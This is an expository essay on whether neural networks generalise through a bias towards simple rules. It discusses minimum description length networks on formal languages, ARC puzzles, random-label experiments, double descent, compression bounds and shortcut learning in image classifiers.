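We can test whether the shortest description is the right rule by using formal languages, where we already know the right rule. For example, the language aⁿbⁿ contains the strings with some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. No deterministic finite automaton (DFA) recognises it, because a DFA has finitely many states and would need a separate one for every possible count. A recurrent neural network can recognise it by keeping the count in one of the numbers it carries forward as it reads a string.

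Lan, Geyer and colleagues (2021), in *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to predict the next symbol while minimising the combined length of a description of the network and a description of the data given the network. They wrote each weight as a fraction, and a network's description grew with its number of units and connections and with the complexity of its operations. This objective does not change smoothly as the weights change, so they couldn't use gradient descent, the usual way to train networks. They instead used a genetic algorithm, which kept 125,000 networks at a time, changed them at random and favoured those with the shortest combined length.

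They compared the results with standard recurrent networks in 84 configurations. Some of these had a penalty on large weights, either on the sum of their absolute values (L1) or on the sum of their squares (L2). The table shows the accuracy of the best network of each kind on test strings, by number of training examples:

| Task | MDL, 100 examples | Standard, 100 examples | MDL, 500 examples | Standard, 500 examples |
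|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 100% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 96.5% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | 68.6% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 99.8% |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | 98.9% | 98.9% | 100% | 98.9% |
| Matched brackets | 69.9% | 10.9% | 100% | 10.8% |

For the first four tasks, accuracy covers only the steps where the earlier symbols determine the next one. For brackets, it is the share of steps where the network gives every illegal symbol a probability below 0.5%.

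A difference between 99.8% and 100% matters a lot for exact correctness, though it would hardly matter to someone who wants low risk. The MDL networks were small enough to analyse by hand, and Lan and colleagues proved that several, including those for aⁿbⁿ and matched brackets, are right on every string of the language.

With only 100 examples, though, MDL did much worse than the standard networks on two of the languages. This may be because the parts of the network that handle a third or fourth letter take more bits to describe than they save on so few strings, as with the 200-bit rule above. The genetic algorithm may also have failed to find better networks.

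In *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning*, Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) later examined the objective separately from the search for a network that optimises it. They built by hand a small LSTM, a standard type of neural network, that handles aⁿbⁿ correctly for every n. They then trained LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent in 3,360 configurations and selected the one that performed best on strings somewhat longer than its training strings. The selected network was trained on 950 strings with n no higher than 21. It was correct up to n = 72, but at n = 73 its count had drifted enough that it accepted strings with one b too few. Its accuracy across all lengths up to n = 1,500 was 77.3%.

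They also scored the two networks, and others close to them, under each objective. With a light L2 penalty, the lowest score was about 37,000 near the correct network and 42 near the faulty one. The faulty network also scored better under L1. With description length, the score was lower near the correct network, at 3,920 against 5,880. The correct network needs some large weights to keep its count exact. One of them, 127, takes few bits to describe but adds 16,129 to the sum of squares. A small weight can also take many bits. In this kind of code, 0.1 takes about a dozen because it is 1/10, while 0.02234 takes nearly 60 because it is 1117/50,000.

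In this comparison, the correct network had a shorter description but larger weights than the faulty one. But Lan and colleagues looked only at small regions around the two networks, and they acknowledge that a faulty network with an even shorter description could exist elsewhere.

Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, searched more widely. For each of six languages, they placed a correct network in the starting population of a genetic algorithm and checked whether each objective would keep it. They tested the final networks on every string up to some limit. For aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the limit was 1,000 above the highest n in training. It was 10 symbols for brackets, 40 for nested sums such as ((1+1)+1), and 20 for a small fragment of English with sentences like "dogs think that dogs sleep". The table shows how far each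 network's prediction cost on the test strings was from the best possible:

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1% | 0.2% | 11.4% | 13.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0% | 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.6% |
| One kind of bracket | 0.1% | 7.5% | 10.7% | 15.1% |
| Two kinds of bracket | 2.0% | 16.1% | 21.3% | 12.5% |
| Nested sums | −0.4% | 1.0% | 1.4% | 7.0% |
| English fragment | 2.0% | 12.6% | 21.0% | 39.4% |

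MDL was closest to the optimum on every language, although L1 was almost as close on aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ. When Abudy and colleagues instead used gradient descent to train the correct networks for three of the languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty, every network moved away from the correct solution. Abudy and colleagues could not include MDL in that test.

They conclude that MDL selects perfect solutions over approximations, but their results for two kinds of bracket are an exception. The correct network they started from takes 579 bits, and MDL replaced it with one of 327 bits that predicts slightly worse. In a second experiment, which allowed changes only to the weights, the algorithm found a network of 490 bits that matched the best possible score. The imperfect network has the lower total because its description is 163 bits shorter and it needs only about 9 more bits to encode the training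 strings. At that rate, it would take nearly 20 times as many strings for the 490-bit network to have the lower total. For this sample, choosing the shortest description did not give the right rule, although the result was much closer to it than what the other penalties produced.

These are small problems, and the experiments began with a correct network because finding one is hard. Lan and colleagues had earlier failed to find a network from scratch that handled two kinds of bracket perfectly. Abudy and colleagues did not test their method on transformers. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proposes description-length objectives for transformers.

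### Puzzles with an intended answer

Unlike the rule for aⁿbⁿ, which follows from a definition, the right rule for an ARC puzzle is whatever the puzzle's maker had in mind. François Chollet published the ARC benchmark, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. In one puzzle, the rule is to extend a green line until it meets a red one, turning whenever it hits a wall.

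*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applies a two-part code to ARC puzzles. For one puzzle, a model that describes almost nothing about the grids takes 18 bits, and the grids then take 12,359 bits, counting each example ten times. A model that captures the rule takes 127 bits but reduces the bits needed for the grids to 1,711, so the total falls from 12,377 to 1,839. Those 1,711 bits are all for the input grids, because the output grids follow from the inputs and the model.

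That approach needs a hand-made language for describing grids. CompressARC, the system Liao and Gu (2025) present in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*, uses a neural network instead. They consider programs that print the whole puzzle with any answer filled in, and they hope the shortest such program will print the intended answer.

The program feeds some numbers into a network, which produces probabilities for the colour of every square. The program's length varies with the number of bits needed to specify the input numbers, starting from random noise, and the number needed to correct the network's output so that it matches the known grids. The missing answer adds no bits, since any answer is allowed. CompressARC starts with a new network for each puzzle and adjusts the input numbers and the weights by gradient descent to minimise the total length. This takes 2,000 steps, or about 20 minutes,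 and uses no data except the puzzle.

CompressARC leaves the network's 76,000 weights out of this total, treating them as a roughly constant number of bits. Even at one bit each, they would take 76,000 bits, while a 30-by-30 grid in ten colours takes only about 3,000. The method therefore finds a short description of the puzzle in a language that the network's design largely determines, not the shortest program in any strict sense.

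CompressARC, which learns from one puzzle at a time, solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles and 34.75% of the training puzzles. It had two guesses per puzzle, and a guess counted only if every square was right. A standard image network trained in the same way solved 0.75%.

Other methods have scored much higher. Liao and Gu list 40% for a brute-force search over rules, 40.3% for a network trained on ARC puzzles, and 87.5% in 2024 for OpenAI's o3, which was trained on internet-scale data. These figures come from different sets of puzzles, so they are only roughly comparable.

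Liao and Gu examined one success in detail, a puzzle in which the colour of each box depends on its direction from the centre. After training, the input numbers contained a table that matched colours to directions, along with the positions of the lines between the boxes. This is close to how a person would describe the rule. In some other runs on the same puzzle, the network lost a piece of information it needed early in training and usually failed to find the answer.

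In another puzzle, the solver must continue a pattern from the edge of the grid to the middle. CompressARC continued it correctly for a short distance, but its output beyond that was a guess. Its layers can extend a pattern over short distances but not long ones, so a rule that a person can state in one sentence has no short description in its language. Liao and Gu designed those layers by hand, using the training puzzles as a guide. They also made the network treat all colours alike and ignore rotations and reflections. Like the one-symbol name in language B, these choices make some descriptions shorter, but here they are descriptions of rules that puzzle makers tend to use.

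The score alone doesn't show why CompressARC fails on the other 80% of evaluation puzzles. The search may have missed a shorter description, as it seems to have done in the failed runs on the coloured boxes, or the intended answer may have a longer description in this language than the wrong one. One could test this by filling in the intended answer on each failed puzzle, training the network on the completed grids, and comparing the total description length with the one CompressARC reached with its own answer. If the intended answer has the longer description, a better search would not help, and the language would have to change.

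## Neural networks that fit random labels

CompressARC is unusual because it was designed to minimise a description length. Engineers train most neural networks without any explicit measure of simplicity. They choose a network with many more weights than there are examples, set the initial weights at random, and use gradient descent to reduce the errors on the sample. The bounds behind the Occam theorem give no useful guarantee for such a large class of hypotheses, but these networks often label new inputs well. A 2016 experiment showed how hard this is to explain.

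### The experiment

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, used CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. They replaced the labels of all 50,000 training photographs with random ones, so there was nothing to learn. They then trained standard image networks on these labels with the same settings as before. The table shows the share of labels that each network got right, without any of the usual precautions against overfitting:

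| Network | Weights | True labels, sample | True labels, new images | Random labels, sample | Random labels, new images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% | 85.8% | 100% | 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% | 76.1% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% | 50.5% | 99.3% | 10.6% |

With random labels, the networks could do no better than guessing on new images, but they still memorised almost the whole sample. Training took only a small constant factor longer than with true labels. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.2% of the random labels. The networks could also fit images of random noise. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted every label, and their error on new images rose steadily with the share of random labels.

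The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the good results on true labels. The small Inception network got 85.8% of new images right with neither a penalty on large weights nor randomly cropped copies of the photographs, compared with 89.1% with both.

### Why the classical bounds no longer help

We can apply the bound for finite classes from the first section to the small Inception network. If each weight takes 32 bits, there are at most 2^(52.8 million) different networks, and with 50,000 examples √(ln|F| / 2n) is about 19. Risk cannot exceed 1, so the bound does not restrict it.

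A better measure of the size of the class would not help. Bounds of this kind hold for every distribution, including one with random labels. With random labels, the network has no errors on the sample and a risk of 90%, so any valid bound for this network and sample size has to allow a gap of 90 percentage points. The bound doesn't depend on the labels, so it is the same for true labels, even though the gap is then only 14 points.

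The same problem affects the VC dimension and a related measure called *Rademacher complexity*, which is the average, over random signs σᵢ of +1 or −1, of

max over h in the class of (1/n) × Σ σᵢ h(xᵢ)

Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can match random labels. It is close to 1 for a class that can fit almost any labelling, which makes a bound based on it useless. Zhang and colleagues also prove that a network doesn't have to be very large to fit random labels. For n inputs of d numbers each, some two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels. For the 50,000 photographs, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, that is 102,352 weights, about 6% of the number in the small Inception network.

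Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the experiment also counts against the possible reply that gradient descent only reaches a small, simple part of the class. A simple class could not have fitted the random labels.

They also describe a problem with noisy data. Suppose label noise gives even the best possible rule a risk of q. A network that fits the sample perfectly has no errors there but a risk of at least q, so the gap between the two is at least q, however large the sample is. The classical theory bounds this gap by a quantity that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, so it can't cover a learner that always fits noisy data perfectly. Fitting everything in the sample, including the noise, is called *interpolation*, and it is *benign* when the learner still predicts well.

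Interpolating models, which fit their training data exactly, can still predict well if the noise in the data affects only a few predictions. Peter Bartlett, Andrea Montanari and Alexander Rakhlin showed in 2021 that some of these models are the sum of a simple part and a spiky part. The simple part determines most predictions, while the spiky part corrects the output at the noisy examples and has little effect elsewhere.

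### Gradient descent with two weights

When many settings of the weights fit the sample perfectly, the training method determines which one we get. A linear model with two weights and one training example illustrates this. If the input is (1, 2) and the answer is 5, the model predicts w₁ + 2w₂, so any weights of the form (1, 2) + t × (2, −1) fit the example, including (3, 1) and (5, 0).

Gradient descent changes the weights by a small multiple of the error times the input:

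new w = w − 0.1 × (prediction − 5) × (1, 2)

Starting from zero, it goes through these steps:

| Step | Weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 |
| 2 | (0.75, 1.5) | 3.75 |
| 3 | (0.875, 1.75) | 4.375 |
| Limit | (1, 2) | 5 |

Every step adds a multiple of (1, 2), so the weights stay on the line through zero and (1, 2). That line is at right angles to (2, −1), the direction in which the solutions differ. The squared norm of a solution is 5 + 5t², so the solution on the line, where t = 0, has the smallest norm. With more weights and examples, each step still adds a combination of the training inputs, and the only such combination that fits the sample is the minimum-norm solution.

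This depends on the starting point and the units, two choices that have nothing to do with the example. If gradient descent starts from (2, −1) instead of zero, it ends at (3, 1). For a new input (2, 1), the minimum-norm solution predicts 4. But if we measure the second feature in units twice as large, the training input becomes (1, 1) and the minimum-norm weights become (2.5, 2.5). The new input becomes (2, 0.5), so the prediction changes to 6.25.

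Zhang and colleagues found that the norm is a poor guide to accuracy when the features change. They fitted a linear model with a very large number of features to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and mislabelled 1.2% of new digits. After they preprocessed the images with a standard filter, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%.

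### Double descent

Statisticians used to expect a U-shaped curve, in which error on new inputs falls as a model gets more parameters and then rises as it begins to fit noise. In 2019, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that the error can fall a second time once a model has more than enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, a pattern called *double descent*. They found it in neural networks, decision trees and linear regression.

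Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, object that outside neural networks the horizontal axis of these graphs combines two different things. In the tree experiment, the experimenters first increased the number of parameters by adding leaves to a single tree. A tree can't have more leaves than there are examples, so they then added parameters by averaging more trees. Adding leaves eventually stops helping, while adding trees keeps reducing the error or leaves it unchanged. The second descent begins where the experimenters switched from adding leaves to adding trees, and Curth and colleagues could move or remove the peak by switching at a different point.

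Linear regression changes in a similar way when the number of features exceeds the number of examples, n. Up to n features, each new feature adds a weight to fit. Beyond n, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to fitting n weights to n combinations of the features, and further features improve the combinations without adding weights to fit.

They therefore count parameters differently. All these models predict by taking a weighted sum of the training labels, with a weight sᵢ(x) on label i for the input x. The *effective number of parameters* is

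n × average over new inputs x of Σ sᵢ(x)²

For instance, a model that averages the labels of the k nearest examples has n/k effective parameters. By this measure, complexity stops rising at the switch, and the graphs are U-shaped again.

They deliberately left out deep networks. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, reports a similar result for a deep network, using a different measure. This measure is roughly the number of directions in which a small change to the weights would noticeably worsen the fit. As the network gets wider, this number rises until the network can interpolate and then falls, along with the error on new images. Both results suggest that the raw number of weights is the wrong measure of a network's complexity.

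### The simplicity proposal

Belkin proposed in 2021 that learners like these generalise because they select the smoothest of the functions that fit the data perfectly, which he called a very pure form of Occam's razor. This would explain the second descent, because a larger network can compute more functions, so the smoothest one that fits may be smoother than any fitting function a smaller network can compute.

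Wilson makes the more general argument that a learner should rule nothing out but should prefer some hypotheses to others. His example is a polynomial of high degree with a penalty on each coefficient wⱼ that grows with the power j:

misfit to the data + Σ γʲ wⱼ², with γ > 1

Suppose we fit a high-degree polynomial with a penalty that is larger for higher powers. If the points lie on a line, the polynomial will be close to a line, because it doesn't need the higher powers and the penalty discourages them. If the points are pure noise, it will use the higher powers to fit them. So it can fit random labels and still do well on simple data, which Zhang and colleagues found surprising in neural networks. In Wilson's tests on three problems, a penalised polynomial of degree 15 did at least as well at every sample size as both a polynomial of degree 2 and an unpenalised one of degree 15.

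Wilson built a preference for simple functions into this polynomial, but nobody does that for an ordinary network. The proposal therefore needs evidence that ordinary networks have this preference anyway and that it is why they generalise.

### Boolean functions of seven inputs

The most direct evidence comes from a larger version of the three-bit example in the first section. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) studied rules that label each string of seven bits yes or no. There are 128 such strings and therefore 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible rules. With only 128 inputs, we can write down everything a network does as a string of 128 labels.

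They first looked at networks before any training. They took a network with ten layers of 40 units, drew its weights at random from a bell curve, and recorded which rule it computed, repeating this 100 million times. They measured each rule's complexity with a method based on Lempel–Ziv compression, a computable substitute for Kolmogorov complexity that gives a low score to a string of labels with many repeated patterns.

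Random networks computed simple rules far more often than complex ones. The probability of a rule fell roughly exponentially with its complexity. Earlier work had found this too, but it had been hard to show that this bias, rather than some other property of networks, caused good generalisation. To test this, Mingard and colleagues needed a way to change the bias.

They found one in the *activation function*, which a network applies to the output of each unit. With tanh, the bias towards simple rules weakens when the random weights come from a wider bell curve. They compared networks whose weights had a standard deviation of 1 with networks whose weights had a standard deviation of 8. They trained both on 64 of the 128 strings until the networks made no errors, then had them label the other 64.

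On simple targets, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse. They typically learned a rule more complex than the target, while the networks with the stronger bias usually learned a simpler one. Both did badly on very complex targets. A learner that picked at random from the 2⁶⁴ rules consistent with the sample did no better than chance on any target.

The weaker bias, at a standard deviation of 8, still made the simplest rules about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule. This was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex rules. Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of rules. At a standard deviation of 1, it also roughly halves the probability of each rule, so the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to have any level of complexity. At 8, the probability falls too slowly to cancel the doubling, so complex rules dominate.

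In another test, they discarded every rule more complex than a set limit. With 100 training strings, the random learner's error rose steadily as they raised the limit above the target's complexity. The strongly biased network's error hardly changed, so that network did not need a limit.

Changing the initial weights could also affect how training proceeds, which might explain the difference in accuracy. Mingard and colleagues partly address this by calculating what would happen without gradient descent. Their calculation combines the probabilities for random networks with how well rules of each complexity fit the data, and it reproduces the main features of trained networks' behaviour.

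This is good evidence that the bias causes good generalisation on simple targets. But the experimenters chose the targets, so the experiment cannot show whether tasks involving photographs or sentences have similarly simple targets. They acknowledge that all three learners would do equally well on average over all possible targets.

### Whether real data are simple in the same way

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) test this in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* by compressing labels. Given the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs, writing down their labels without a model takes about 166,000 bits, because each label is one of ten classes. A two-part code, consisting of a compressed network and the labels encoded using its predictions, was far shorter. This method also compressed the labels of most of the tabular datasets they tried.

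Goldblum and colleagues prove that if labels are random, then with high probability a classifier can do much better than guessing on the sample only if its description is about as long as the list of labels. A network that fits random CIFAR-10 labels perfectly therefore takes about 166,000 bits to describe, however well it is compressed. They present this as a new no-free-lunch theorem. It applies to almost all labellings, but the labels people care about seem to be exceptions.

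They also looked for a preference for simplicity outside the domains the models were designed for. They trained image networks on tables of airline delays and advert clicks, with the columns arranged as if they were pixels. The networks could still be compressed enough to guarantee much of their accuracy on new rows. GPT-3, an early large language model, gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that a short formula could generate. This preference was stronger in larger versions, and was present to some degree even in language models with random weights.

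These results support the idea that one kind of network can be useful in many domains. They don't show that it is the best choice in any of them, because the comparison is with random labels.

### What compression can guarantee

A compressed network can also have a guarantee of its own. Suppose we fix a code before seeing the data, and a network takes L bits in that code. With probability at least 1 − δ,

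risk ≤ error rate on the sample + √( (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

This is a version of the structural risk minimisation bound in which each hypothesis has its own weight, 2^(−L). The bound doesn't depend on how many parameters the network has or what other labels it could have fitted.

Wilson cites a 2022 result by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues, which guarantees with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. For the formula above to give that figure, a network with no errors on the sample would have to be compressed to about 4,000 bits, or half a kilobyte. A network that fits random labels needs about 166,000 bits, for which the formula gives a bound above 100%. Unlike the classical bounds, this one therefore distinguishes between the real and random labels in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues. Wilson concludes that understanding deep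 learning never required rethinking generalisation.

However, the guarantee often applies to a different network from the one people use. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first non-trivial bounds of this kind for language models, including some with more than 800 million weights. It reports that larger models compressed better and got better guarantees. But according to *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), the compressed models wrote ungrammatical text. The earlier bounds treated each document as one example, and there were too few documents for a good guarantee without severe compression. The later paper counts tokens (words or parts of words) instead, and obtains bounds for models with up to 70 billion weights. It also notes that the best bounds for image networks require large changes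 to how people train them.

### Small weights and short programs

The two measures in this section, weight norm and description length, can rank networks differently. In the previous section's counting experiments, the correct network had a shorter description but larger weights than the faulty one. Musat (2026) proves in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* that, for one kind of network, the two measures agree in the limit.

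The theorem is about a transformer that applies the same layer again and again and can use as much memory as it needs. It can therefore run any program. Each weight is a multiple of a fixed step δ and can't exceed a fixed maximum. Let K be the Kolmogorov complexity of a function. As K grows, the smallest norm of any such network that computes the function satisfies

‖w‖ᵖ / δᵖ ≈ K / log₂ K

where ‖w‖ᵖ is the sum of the absolute weights, each raised to the power p. The ratio of the two sides approaches 1. If the shortest program has a million bits, the right-hand side is about 50,000.

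The proof works in both directions. Every non-zero weight is at least δ in size, so a network with a small norm has few of them. A short program can therefore describe the network by listing their positions, each of which takes roughly as many bits as the logarithm of the number of non-zero weights. In the other direction, one can store a program in the positions of the non-zero weights in a large, mostly zero table, and have the rest of the network read and run it. Each non-zero weight then stores about log₂ K bits.

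The result does not contradict the counting experiments, which compared two networks of the same small size, one of which needed a large weight to count accurately. Musat lets the network grow, so it can use many small weights instead of one large one. The fixed step also matters, because a weight of 0.0001 adds almost nothing to an ordinary norm, but in Musat's setting the smallest non-zero weight always adds the same amount.

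Musat derives a risk bound that depends on the norm of the weights, not their number. For a network that fits n examples perfectly, the bound is roughly ‖w‖ᵖ log₂‖w‖ᵖ / (δᵖ n), plus smaller terms. It is another compression bound, and it uses the norm to limit the description length.

The theorem describes the network with the smallest possible norm, which gradient descent may not find. The theorem also doesn't extend to random weights in the way the work on Boolean functions might suggest. Musat proves that if one draws the weights of larger and larger looped networks independently, either almost none of the networks have a small norm or almost all of them never produce any output. Like the invariance theorem, the result is about the limit, so it doesn't settle which of two rules is simpler for a finite sample.

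### The missing step

Sterkenburg and colleagues accept that these learners have a bias, but they object to the usual explanation. Researchers identify a bias towards functions with some mathematical property, such as a low norm, smoothness or a short description. They then call that property simplicity and assume that a bias towards simplicity is good. Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that the only support for this assumption is the name "simplicity".

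Classical theory can justify preferring small classes of models with a theorem, but there seems to be no known theorem for preferring simple individual models. Norm-based bounds use a trained network's norm to pick out a class of networks, and they usually give no useful guarantee when the network fits its training data exactly.

Compression bounds are the hardest case for them, because these bounds do assign a number to an individual network. They reply that such a bound is tight only if the networks that fit the data happen to be short in the chosen code, which is an assumption about the problem. I think both sides are partly right. Once a network has fitted the sample and is known to be short, its guarantee holds without assuming that the world is simple. But the same guarantee would hold for an elaborate rule with a short description in the code, and the theorem doesn't explain why a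 short network could fit photographs of cats. We can therefore use the bound to certify a particular network, but we still need to explain why training so often produces networks that are short and fit the data.

### Tasks where the bias hurts

If simplicity were good in general, weakening the bias towards it would usually make networks worse. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* by changing the activation function. The standard choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. Earlier work had found that ReLU is largely responsible for the bias. For each task, they had a program learn a replacement made of about 50 connected straight segments, which could take any shape. The program repeatedly trained a new network with the current function and adjusted the function to improve accuracy on examples held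 back from training. They measured a trained network's complexity by how much its output goes up and down between pairs of training inputs.

On four standard image datasets, the learned functions were hardly better than ReLU. A search that started from ReLU ended with a smooth version of it that many engineers already use. The usual bias therefore seems close to the best available for image classification.

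The results changed when Teney and colleagues used the same images but had the network output the class number instead of choosing among ten separate classes. They rounded the output to the nearest whole number. ReLU networks did worse on this task, and learned activation functions clearly improved their accuracy. The more accurate networks also computed more complex functions.

They found similar improvements on tabular data. ReLU networks were often less accurate than decision trees across 16 datasets, and learned activation functions closed the gap. In a table, a small change in one column, such as the day of the week, can change the right answer abruptly, and a ReLU network tends to smooth over these jumps. The best level of complexity varied between datasets and was low for some.

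The largest difference was on 22 arithmetic tasks, such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder. A single activation function learned from all the tasks averaged 61.5% accuracy, compared with 19.9% for ReLU.

These were small, simple networks, so the results may not carry over to the best current ones, which could already weaken the bias in other ways. Measured complexity also doesn't fully explain accuracy, since networks with the same measured complexity differed in accuracy on one collection of images. But the experiments are strong evidence against a universal preference for the kind of simplicity that ReLU networks have. They are compatible with what Goldblum and colleagues found on tabular data, because a bias can be much better than no bias and still be worse than a different bias.

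### Three ways to supply the missing assumption

Sterkenburg and colleagues consider three ways to explain why the bias is a good one, without endorsing any of them.

One explanation is that the world itself is simple. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen proposes treating simpler propositions as more likely to be laws of nature. He accepts that nobody can ultimately justify this, but thinks we need some such principle to reason from experience at all. Even if he is right, simple laws can produce complicated data, and we can't work out from a principle about physics which function of the pixels identifies cats. Another problem is that the bias of ReLU networks failed on tables and arithmetic. Those tasks might be simple in some other language, but then the simplicity of the world doesn't explain why the networks' particular bias works on other tasks.

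Another possibility is that people make the data simple when they collect and label them. For CIFAR-10, people chose ten clearly different classes and cropped the photographs around one object. This explanation is easier to test. The compressed labels support it to some extent, as does the experiment in which Teney and colleagues kept the images, changed only the form of the answer, and found that a different bias worked best. The explanation works less well for language models, because much of their training text comes from the internet with little selection. One could test it further by training the same network on carefully selected and unselected data from one domain, and checking whether the advantage of a simplicity bias shrinks on the unselected data.

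The third option is to give up on a general principle and look for assumptions that hold in particular domains. Robert Batterman and James Woodward argue that the pixels of real photographs have characteristic correlations, which follow similar patterns at different scales, and that deep networks are well suited to finding them. This option fits the evidence best, since ReLU does well on images and badly on arithmetic. Local assumptions need not be very narrow, since an activation function that Teney and colleagues learned for one arithmetic task often helped with others.

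The drawback is that each domain needs its own explanation, which is easy to invent after seeing which network did well. A real test would be to measure some property of a dataset before training and use it to predict which bias will work best. Teney and colleagues list this as an open problem.

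## Image classifiers that learn a simpler rule than the intended one

The usual bias of neural networks suits photographs better than tables or arithmetic, but it can still lead to the wrong rule if something simple in the photographs happens to correlate with the label. A network that learns to recognise cows may rely on the grass, because most cows in its sample stand on grass. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) calls such a rule a *shortcut*. It does well on new examples from the same source as the sample but fails on examples from elsewhere, such as photographs of cows on a beach.

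### A digit joined to a vehicle

It is hard to list all the features that a network could use in a real photograph. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) therefore uses constructed images in which only two things predict the label. One half of each image is a handwritten digit, and the other half is a small photograph of a vehicle. The first class always pairs a 0 with a car, and the second always pairs a 1 with a truck, so a classifier can use either half. The digits are easier to tell apart, but GoogLeNet, a standard image network, still got 95.4% of the vehicles right when it had only them to go on.

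Shah and colleagues trained four standard networks on 50,000 of the joined images, and all four reached 100% accuracy. They then scrambled one half of the test images by swapping in the same half of other images at random, which breaks its link with the label. The table shows how well each network separated the two classes, on a scale (AUC) where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Network | Intact images | Vehicles scrambled | Digits scrambled |
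|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| GoogLeNet | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| ResNet50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| DenseNet121 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |

The networks had learned to read the digit, and the vehicle had no effect on their answers.

In another experiment, the simple feature was also the less accurate one. Each input was a list of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the classes with 95% accuracy. Each of the other numbers separated them perfectly but required six thresholds, because the classes alternated in seven bands. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if the boundary between the classes needs fewer straight pieces, which here means fewer thresholds. Small networks classified 94% to 95% of new inputs correctly, but only about 50% when the first number was scrambled. Networks of the same size reached 100% when trained without that number.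 So the preference for the simple feature raised the risk even on inputs from the same distribution.

Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that researchers have mostly shown this effect on artificial datasets like these, where they put the features in themselves, because nobody has a general, rigorous definition of a feature.

### Why held-out examples do not reveal the problem

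Engineers usually test a classifier on examples held back from training. The joined images come from a source in which a 0 always appears with a car and a 1 with a truck. The digit rule and the vehicle rule therefore both have zero risk and zero generalisation gap, so both generalise perfectly by the i.i.d. definition.

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) extends the point to all hypotheses whose risk is at most ε. Wherever two of them disagree, at least one is wrong, so they disagree on a new example from the same source with probability at most 2ε. If ε is 0.1%, two such rules give different labels to at most 20 of 10,000 held-out images on average, however differently they work. But the digit rule and the vehicle rule always disagree on an image that joins a 0 to a truck. If all four pairings become equally common and the vehicle determines the label, the digit rule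 is wrong half the time. A larger held-out set from the original source would not help detect this error, because it would contain none of the new pairings.

Geirhos and colleagues trained a simple network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The stars were also larger, so shape, position and the number of white pixels all predicted the label. The network learned position. Most people would expect it to use shape, but nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the intended rule, and they say that the intended rule is "in the eye of the beholder".

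*Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a dataset of people doing activities in typical places, such as climbing on rock. The intended task is to recognise the activity, but the same photographs and labels would also suit the task of recognising the place.

### Equal test scores and different behaviour

All four networks learned the same rule from the joined images, but in practice chance can affect which rule a network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many different models with equally good held-out scores. They tested for this by repeating the training with different random numbers and comparing the resulting models on unfamiliar kinds of data.

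D'Amour and colleagues trained ten versions of a network that looks for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. The versions differed only in the random weights at the start of the final stage of training. They tested all ten on 3,712 images from the usual sources and on 287 images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. The ten models' scores varied more on the new camera. Scores always vary more on a smaller test set, but the difference was still significant in a statistical test that allows for this (z = 2.47, one-sided p = 0.007). For two of the models, they also compared the predicted probabilities of disease with how often patients had it. By this measure, the two models were nearly identical on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different on the new one, so a clinic with the new camera could not have used the standard test to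 choose between them.

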